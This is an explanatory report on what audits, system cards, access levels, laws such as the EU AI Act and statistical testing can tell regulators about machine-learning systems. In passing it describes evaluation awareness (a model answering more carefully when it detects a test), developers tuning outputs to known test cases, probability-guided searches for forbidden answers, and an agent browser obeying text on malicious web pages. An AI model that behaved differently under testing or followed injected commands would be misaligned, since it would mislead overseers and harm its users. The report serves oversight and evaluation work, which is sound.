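# Technical transparency tools for machine-learning systems: what they can and cannot tell regulators

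## What regulators want to know and which tools answer

Transparency tools are the documents, tests and technical methods that people outside a development team use to learn how a machine-learning system behaves. Developers train such a system by running a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit example data. Nobody can read the finished weights the way an engineer reads ordinary code, so a regulator who supervises banks, employers or AI companies relies on indirect evidence: the developer's reports, test results, outside auditors' findings, and whatever researchers can work out about the system's internal computations.

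A rule's value depends on the quality of the evidence that it is being followed. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, states that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." The article considers how far a qualified expert could verify each technical item in two checklists for public bodies that buy AI, one from the World Economic Forum and one from the Canadian government. It finds that most can be verified only partly.

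Two systems will serve as examples. One is a bank's credit model, which takes a few dozen facts about an applicant and returns a probability of default. The bank refuses the loan if that probability is above a cutoff. The other is a general-purpose chatbot, which takes any text and returns more text. Millions of people use it for purposes the developer never listed.

### Five different questions

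"Can the system do X?" is a question about capability, and one clear demonstration is enough to answer yes. If a tester gets a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email in Dutch, the chatbot has that capability, even if it refuses later requests. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the tester may not have tried hard enough to draw it out, a process researchers call elicitation.

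Answering "How often does it do X?" requires a count over many inputs and a statement of which inputs were used. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, separates what a system is able to do from its propensity, meaning its tendency to do one thing rather than another. Its example is GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, which usually declined to produce harmful content but could be made to produce it with the right wording. A regulator who knew only that the model could produce such content, or only that it usually declined, would have misjudged it.

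The question "Does it never do X?" is much harder to answer. A developer may tell a regulator that a model has no hidden objective, or a bank may say that its model never penalises a postcode. Tests that failed to find the fault support such claims only weakly.

An applicant who is refused a loan may ask why the system decided her case as it did. An accuracy figure for the whole portfolio is no use to her, and sometimes an explanation is no use either. *Directions of Technical Innovation* describes a person who doubts the result of a COVID test based on a voice recording, and who would be better served by an ordinary COVID test than by an explanation of the voice features.

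The last question, "does the company follow its own rules?", is about the company's conduct and has little to do with the model. A developer may have promised to run certain tests before each release, and a bank may have promised that a person reviews every refusal. The evidence of whether they kept these promises is in records, emails and what staff remember.

These questions are easy to confuse. A company that answers "does it never do this?" with "we saw it in 0.1% of tests" has answered the question about frequency, perhaps honestly.

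### The tools

Developer reports are the easiest source for regulators to obtain. For a large language model, the main report is usually a system card, which the developer publishes at release to describe tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses what to include, subject to any legal requirements.

An evaluation is a test that scores a model or system on chosen inputs. An audit is a check of claims about a system, or of its compliance with a standard, by someone who was not on the team that built it. Audits often contain evaluations but can cover more. Sharkey and colleagues list system evaluations as one of five kinds of audit, alongside audits of security, deployment, training design and company governance. An auditor can do most of the work for those other four without prompting the system.

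Explanations of single decisions mostly come from "post-hoc" methods, which are separate from the model and compute an account after the decision. A common form is the counterfactual, the nearest set of inputs that would have changed the outcome. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €4,000 higher. Somebody has to define "nearest" by deciding, for instance, whether €4,000 of income is a smaller step than two more years in the same job, and a different definition gives the applicant a different explanation of the same refusal.

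Interpretability methods aim to identify which of a model's internal computations produce a behaviour. They are the only tools here meant to show what a model is doing on inputs nobody has tried. But there are no agreed standards of proof for their results, so a regulator has no standard checklist for assessing one in a filing. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues also warn that small choices, such as which metric to compute, can change which components seem to matter most.

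Logs record a system's inputs and outputs during real use, whereas most of the other tools have to infer how the deployed system behaves. But someone must decide beforehand what to store, so a regulator who later thinks of a new question can only try to answer it from the data the company kept. *Directions of Technical Innovation* points out that when logs are monitored automatically, engineers get more false alarms as they watch more measures at once.

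### Model and system

The model is the trained network, defined by its weights. The system is the model together with its prompts, filters, tools and interface, as people use it. Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about the other.

Sharkey and colleagues give an example of how a system's abilities can differ from those of the model inside it. A model may be unable to carry out cyberattacks, but the system may gain that ability, without any change to the model's weights, if someone adds the manual for a piece of attack software to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede whatever the user types. A database the system can search for facts can have a similar effect, and so can tools. GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers, they write, but with web access it could find a calculator. They call such resources affordances, and recommend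 an audit whenever a developer proposes to widen them. That seems right, but it is a demanding standard because a company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon.

The credit model is also part of a larger system, which includes the feed that supplies income data, the approval cutoff, and the clerk who can overrule a refusal. Moving the cutoff changes thousands of decisions without changing the model.

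The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, with one set of duties for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems in high-risk uses. It also defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is in the text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

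### What an auditor can see

How much an audit can find depends on the access the company gives the auditor. The standard terms for the kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts them to AI and identifies which techniques each kind of access permits.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run a test set or try tricky prompts written by hand, but not to study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the request before it reached the model. The difference matters if the company later replaces the filter.

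Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, most commonly the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. An auditor who sees these can tell when changing a prompt has made a forbidden answer fairly likely instead of very unlikely, and can keep changing the prompt in that direction. An auditor who sees only the outputs would get what looks like the same refusal to both prompts.

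White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the output. The auditor can then use an algorithm to search for inputs that cause failures. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it still has an ability that the developer trained it to suppress. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. To check whether a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals, an auditor with black-box access can collect conversations and look for a difference. White-box access also lets her train a simple classifier on the model's activations and see whether it can recover the user's politics from them. If it can't,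 that is stronger evidence than any number of transcripts that the model will reliably not tailor its answers in this way, although Casper and colleagues add that methods for reading internal representations are imperfect.

They also describe a halfway arrangement, "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. In their table of techniques, every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning test works under this arrangement, and full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights.

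Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details. An auditor can have it with or without the other kinds of access. An auditor who has all the weights of the credit model cannot tell from the weights alone that the bank trained it only on applicants from one region, or that an internal test in March went badly and nobody acted on it. Answering the question about a company's own rules depends almost entirely on outside-the-box access.

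| Access | What the auditor gets | A test it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Scoring the system on a set of prompts |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as word probabilities | Searching for failures by following those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients | Fine-tuning to look for suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents, internal results | Tracing a fault to the data or decision behind it |

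The paper argues for white-box access, and three of its authors came from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and has an interest in gaining such access. Its main technical argument still holds, because an auditor with white-box access can also run every black-box test. The paper also acknowledges that some of the most effective attacks on language models have come from people writing prompts by hand, which requires only black-box access.

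Companies have two objections to giving auditors access to the internals of their systems. The first is that it adds nothing. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, and it is hard to see how it could be true for anything beyond performance on the inputs tried. The second objection, that access could lead to leaks, is serious, since anyone who stole the weights would have the company's product, which might also be dangerous. Casper and colleagues propose bringing the auditor to the model, through restricted interfaces, secure rooms on the company's premises and the confidentiality duties that already bind financial auditors. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which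 employs over 300 inspectors for on-site visits to nuclear facilities. The interfaces are the weak part of this proposal, because they acknowledge that designing one that is comprehensive, flexible and secure is still a research problem.

### From a test result to behaviour in use

A test result shows how one version of one system performed on certain inputs, scored in a certain way. Regulators want to know how the system affects the public. They can infer this from a test result only if four conditions hold.

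The tested system must be the one in use. Evaluating the chatbot's model through a developer interface, without the consumer app's filters and system prompt, tests a system that customers don't use. The model may seem more harmful than the product because it lacks the filters, or less harmful because it also lacks the search tool that lets the product do harm. For the bank, the more common problem is that the audit goes out of date. An auditor examined the model in January, and the bank retrained it in June.

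The test inputs must represent real use. Suppose the credit model misjudges 2% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed applicants. If one in ten applicants in the test sample is self-employed, the overall error rate is 2.8%. If the bank then markets the loan to freelancers and four in ten applicants are self-employed, the rate rises to 5.2%, although the model has not changed. Representative inputs are harder to choose for the chatbot, because the bank can list the kinds of people who apply but the chatbot's developer has to guess what people will type. Casper and colleagues note that black-box results are biased towards whatever the evaluators thought to try.

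This condition hardly matters when a regulator asks whether a system can do X, because a single prompt that produces X is enough proof, however unusual the prompt. But the reliability of an estimate of how often the system does X depends almost entirely on whether the condition holds.

The score must measure the property the regulator is asking about. A regulator who asks whether the credit model discriminates may receive a table showing equal approval rates for men and women. That finding is real, but as Casper and colleagues observe, a system can pass a simple statistical test like this and still have undesirable biases in how it reaches its decisions. Similarly, a developer may report that the chatbot refused 99% of a list of dangerous requests. This score measures the chatbot's willingness to answer those requests as worded, so a reader cannot conclude from it that the chatbot lacks the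 dangerous knowledge.

Finally, the system must behave the same when someone tests it. An ordinary credit model easily meets this condition because it is a fixed formula, so the same applicant gets the same score whoever enters the numbers. The chatbot can fail in two ways. A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on exactly those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. The model may also detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it answers more carefully when prompts look like tests, its score describes only how it behaves in tests, and more prompts of the same kind would only measure that behavior more precisely.

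### What the laws call for

Legislators have drawn on nearly all of these tools, and the EU AI Act draws on most of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions must state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system "and which can be expected". The quoted words extend the test result to daily use, and that claim is true only where the four conditions hold. The instructions are meant for deployers such as the bank that bought the credit model, and the refused applicant and the public get nothing directly from this requirement.

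The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a bank installs a credit model in 2026 and does not change its design, the provider may never have to supply Article 13 instructions for it.

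The duties for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the chatbot, came earlier. Article 53 requires technical documentation, which the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, can request. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* dates this duty from 2 August 2025. For the most advanced models, Article 55 also requires evaluation and documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the wording that evaluation must be "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Because this evaluation covers the model, a provider could do it thoroughly and still leave a regulator unsure about the app.

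Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it, with access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" (European Commission, *Article 92*). (An API is an interface through which one program queries another.) In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified what this access can include. The Commission may ask for the model weights, the hosting infrastructure, the means to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew only of voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary systems, with black-box access and a little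 documentation. On paper, a European regulator can now request everything listed in their table.

The same regulation lets the Commission have the provider turn off logging of the Commission's access when the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This is a sensible safeguard for the fourth condition, since developers can't prepare for test questions they can't see, but it doesn't address models that behave differently when their input looks like a test.

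The Omnibus also extended the AI Office's authority to many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, including the typical chatbot. For these systems, its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain its system. These powers are suited to checking whether a company follows its own rules, and no evaluation score could replace them.

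Other laws each rely on one or two tools. The EU's Digital Services Act relies on reports and independent audits for the largest online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 relies on a bias audit of automated hiring tools. The state laws for developers of the most capable models rely mainly on what those developers publish and report about themselves.

| Law | Tool it calls for | Applies from |
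|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions for deployers: accuracy, known limits, help with outputs and logs | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports for the most advanced models | 2 August 2025 |
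| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Information on demand; evaluations by the AI Office or its experts | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Transparency reports and independent audits of very large platforms | In force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Bias audits of automated hiring tools | In force |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and release reports; incident reports | In force |
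| New York RAISE Act | Published safety protocols; incident reports | 1 January 2027 |

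## What developers disclose in their own reports

Researchers proposed the first standard reports on machine-learning systems in the late 2010s. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet recording who made it, how they collected the data and what it was suitable for. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and give its test results separately for different groups of people. A model card for the bank's credit model would have given separate error rates for salaried and self-employed applicants, which would have warned a regulator before the bank began lending to freelancers.

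Model cards suit models built for a single task. A chatbot has too many uses to list, and its developer also has to consider deliberate misuse. Developers of large language models therefore moved to system cards, which are longer and give much of their space to dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Some companies and researchers call the same kind of document a model card or a model report.

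### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. For Article 53, the Code supplies a Model Documentation Form, where the provider records the model's size, architecture, release date and intended uses, how it was trained and on what kinds of data, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The form marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. The AI Office and national authorities see their entries only if they ask, and the public sees only what the provider chooses to publish.

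Providers of the most advanced models must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time they release the model. The report must describe what the model can do and tends to do, explain why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable, and document the evaluations behind that judgement. It must include random samples of test inputs and outputs so that officials can judge the results themselves. The provider has to publish a summary only as far as this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details from it.

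California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on publication. A developer that releases a new frontier model (roughly, one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) must post a transparency report that includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that affect security, but they must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models.

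SB 53 requires summaries, so a company can probably comply without publishing any test questions or saying how many attempts the model had at each one. A European official with the Model Report should be able to read some of the model's answers.

### How much companies publish

The most thorough count of public disclosures is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 13 companies on their flagship models as of about May 2025, before either set of rules applied. The Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the computing power used in the final training run, and another is whether it tested the model's risks before release and published the results. Thirty-four indicators concern the inputs to the model, such as data and labour, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its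 distribution and use.

Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Two team members independently scored every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The team settled the other 138 by discussion. Companies could respond to their provisional scores, and by the end of this stage the average score had risen by 9.71 points. This increase is almost a quarter of the final average, so a company's score partly reflects how much work it put into responding, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

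The average company score in the Index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about inputs, where they earned 27% of the available points on average, compared with 46% for the model and 49% for distribution and use. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, which had been a basic part of a model card.

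The drop from the 2024 average of 58 is weaker evidence than it appears that the industry became much more secretive in a year, because both the indicators and the group of companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Another 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues had reworked the remaining 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition had agreed to submit reports, while almost half of those in the 2025 edition had not.

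Cases where a developer stopped disclosing specific information are better evidence. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it was still among the three highest scorers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's total fell from 60 to 31 and notes that the criteria changed. The new indicators probably don't explain all of that drop, since Amazon lost only two points under the same change.

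The indicators on evaluation are the most useful to a regulator interpreting test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested risks before release and reported the results at release, but only IBM did so in a form that others could reproduce. No company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

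Other gaps make it hard to apply a test result to the product in use. Six companies had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so an outsider may struggle to tell whether customers still get the tested model. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic had published an analysis of a million consumer conversations, which gives some idea of what people type into its chatbot, but for most of the others a regulator would have to guess whether the test inputs resembled real use.

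### Products built on another company's model

Many companies that sell AI products did not train the model inside them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 AI agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. These systems carry out tasks, such as filling in forms or updating customer records, with limited human involvement. The researchers completed 45 fields for each agent from public information available by the end of 2025, without testing the agents. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

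Eight of the fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those fields. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Agents sold to businesses had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries in the eight fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents but does not publish the methods or the results.

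Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and a seller could point to those models' system cards. Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, which makes the results look worse but suits a regulator interested in the whole system. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that carries out tasks without stopping for the user's approval. In 2025, outside security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as commands, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of it.

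Such counts also depend on judgement. The paper's findings list four agents with their own system cards (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), while its case study of ChatGPT Agent mentions only two.

### One test result

A company can earn a point in an index by publishing its risk evaluations and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation (how testers tried to bring out the model's abilities), the model's performance, comparison scores, and how the results were interpreted. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those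 for human and automated grading. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it well.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available, so the typical report of the time was probably worse. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, then all three met to settle differences. They also invited the companies to object. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but no single test came close. The best-reported test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met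 5 of 19.

One result from the o3 report shows why the missing details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find the problem in a laboratory procedure. Its older model, o1, had also scored 59%. A regulator who saw only those scores would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at helping someone in a virology laboratory.

OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one answer from a list. After the o3 report came out, SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. With five options, the chance of guessing correctly falls from one in five to one in 31. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The equal scores in OpenAI's report may therefore have come from a ceiling in the easier version. OpenAI could not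 have followed SecureBio's later recommendation, but it could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference between the models.

| What a regulator would need | Did the o3 report give it for this test? |
|---|---|
| The answer format | Yes, one answer from a list |
| Scores of human experts | Yes |
| A margin of error | No |
| The likely effect of the answer format on the scores | No |
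| A sample question with an answer | No |
| Full details of elicitation, such as prompts, tools and number of attempts | No |
| A result that would have shown OpenAI's conclusion to be wrong | No |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill. If a test has 100 independent questions, the 95% margin of error around a score of 59% is about ten points either way, so a developer that sets its danger threshold at 65% cannot safely say that the model is below it. One extra line in the report would tell the reader this. The Gemini report did give confidence intervals for its version of the virology test, but it left out the human scores and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to all six of Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the others. (For the virology test the comparison is rough,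 since the experts had taken the harder version.)

None of the three reports gave a sample question, enough detail about elicitation (how testers tried to get the model's best performance), or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. The Claude 4 report includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but the description does not show whether they test factual recall or planning. The missing details on elicitation matter most when a score is low, because the model may be capable of more than the test drew out.

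Even a report that met every criterion might not let a regulator repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a test may use private questions or a version of the model that only the company can access. A regulator would then need the kind of access that Article 92 of the AI Act provides.

### What outsiders cannot assess

Public authorities also publish reports on the algorithms they use, in databases called algorithm registers. Amsterdam and Helsinki started the first city registers in 2020, and the UK made its register mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, examined two German platforms. One is run for the federal administration and described 115 AI systems in active use in May 2026. The other is a broader catalogue of about 1,300 AI projects in Germany. The researchers turned an existing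 proposal for a national register into checklists and marked each item "Yes", "No", "Partially" or "No Access".

The label "No Access" marks items that an outsider cannot check, such as how a platform encrypts its data or controls who can log in. It does not mean that the platform has failed on that item. Staufer and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study of agents, writing "none found" where they saw no public information and "none" where they could confirm that a feature was absent. So the count of 25 agents without published safety results reflects what companies chose to publish, and some of them may have tested their agents thoroughly without releasing the results.

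The marks are less informative when added together. The federal platform has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system Peljto and colleagues analysed, with no reason given. They still marked the item "Partially" because the fields existed. They also warn that their summary charts give every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

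A register can also look complete because its operators left out the difficult cases. The German researchers found no entries from the federal police or the Federal Criminal Police, despite credible reports that law enforcement uses AI. They cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which found that in the Netherlands more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Definitions can also exclude systems. Peljto and colleagues note that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines give logistic regression, a standard technique for credit scoring, as an example of something that is not AI, so a register that follows them might omit the bank's credit model.

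Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in the entries made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. This benefit doesn't depend on outside readers. Reporting duties on AI companies may have the same effect, but researchers can't detect it by reading only the finished reports.

None of these studies tests whether a disclosure is true. IBM told the Transparency Index that one of its Granite 3 models had cost about $10 million to build, and it earned a point for disclosing the figure. The index's method does not include checking IBM's accounts. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be careful, but the state still needs a way to find out when a statement is false.

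Selective reporting is even harder to detect. If a developer ran ten risk tests and published only the eight with reassuring results, a reader using STREAM could give all eight full marks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. McCaslin and colleagues describe a subtler form, in which a company tests the model only with its safeguards switched on. The published figures may all be accurate, but they will understate how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed those safeguards.

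### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers give several reasons for disclosing little, some better than others. Of the ten companies that did not take part in the Transparency Index, one told Wan and colleagues that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third said that this sort of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

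Trade secrets are a more serious reason for withholding information. A company that has spent heavily on computing power may regard the details as an advantage over its competitors, and one that copyright holders are suing has little to gain from listing its training data. Publishing the results of risk tests may also help future claimants in court. Wan and colleagues reply that companies in the same market disclose very different amounts, which suggests to them that disclosure is mostly a choice. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Google, which are competing to build the most capable model and probably have more to lose by revealing their methods.

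The strongest argument for withholding details is security. A detailed account of how a model was tested on biological weapons could help someone build one, and publishing the questions could ruin the test, because later models might train on them. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. STREAM gives credit for this, so a company doesn't lose marks for withholding those details from the public. To protect the test questions, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample, with parts blacked out if necessary.

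Companies can also cite security to withhold more than security requires. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed their measures to prevent theft of their models' weights. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosing this level of detail carries little or no risk.

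Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, according to Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) in *Prompt Governance?*, for reasons that include protecting proprietary information and making it harder for attackers to get round the instructions. Some companies publish theirs, but a published prompt shows a regulator only what the company wants the system to do. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow them. A regulator who relies on a published copy would also need to know its date.

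Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and like Casper and colleagues they want independent auditors to see them under secure conditions. Several contributors to the Brundage paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. The EU Code already applies part of this idea by having developers send the full Model Report to the AI Office, so trade secrets and security are mainly reasons for limiting what the public sees.

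## What can be proved by querying a system

A regulator with access to a system can test its behavior by sending it her own inputs and studying the outputs, rather than relying on the developer's description. There are mathematical limits on what she can conclude from these tests, and some of these limits apply no matter how well she chooses the inputs.

### A clean test record

If a tester holds 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and sees no harmful answer, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a test of this size would miss it more than a third of the time.

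To find out how high the true rate could be, call it p. The chance that a single test comes out clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. The exact number of clean tests needed for a given bound p is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula to decide when a run of trials without an event is long enough to stop.

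For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day with the chatbot, the tests cannot rule out 30,000 harmful answers a day. To show that the rate was below one in ten million, or ten harmful answers a day, a developer would need 30 million clean tests.

The 30,000 is an upper bound, and the true number may be far lower. If the rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n tests would have less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful answers. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, since that probability also depends on what the regulator knew before the tests. A single harmful answer in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the developer then retrained the model to remove the fault, the tester would have to start counting again, because the retrained model would be a new one.

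The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the tester had only 100 prompts and sent each one 100 times, and each prompt either always or never produced a harmful answer, she would have learned about only 100 prompts. Her bound would then be 3%, or three million conversations a day. In practice repeated answers vary somewhat, so the correct bound would lie between 3% and the formula's figure for 10,000 independent tests, but a reader can't work out where from a report that gives only the total number of tests.

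The test inputs must also reflect the mix of conversations in real use. The tester may have used only short conversations, while 1% of real ones run to more than 50 messages and the chatbot gives a harmful answer in a tenth of those. That makes 100,000 harmful answers a day, more than three times the supposed ceiling, even though her arithmetic was correct. She could avoid this by drawing her test inputs from logs of real conversations, as long as next month's users resemble last month's.

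Finally, the formula assumes that every answer is graded correctly. Testers often use another language model as the grader, and if it misses half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. The result also depends on how harm is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by the expected number of queries, as above, and finds that the comparison between models changes with the definition of failure.

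### Rare answers to the same question

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a tester misses by asking only once. They sent 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks, to five small models whose weights are public. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For the best of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

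An automated grader produced these figures, and with so many answers, even a tiny error rate can distort them. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, those errors alone would make about 63% of the requests appear to have produced a harmful answer. The low figure for the best model suggests that the grader made fewer errors than that, unless its error rate was much higher on some models' answers than on others'.

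Angell and colleagues also describe a more efficient way to estimate such rates, called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers. They then weight each of its answers by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. The auditor needs the model's weights to use it, so its efficiency is another practical argument for white-box access.

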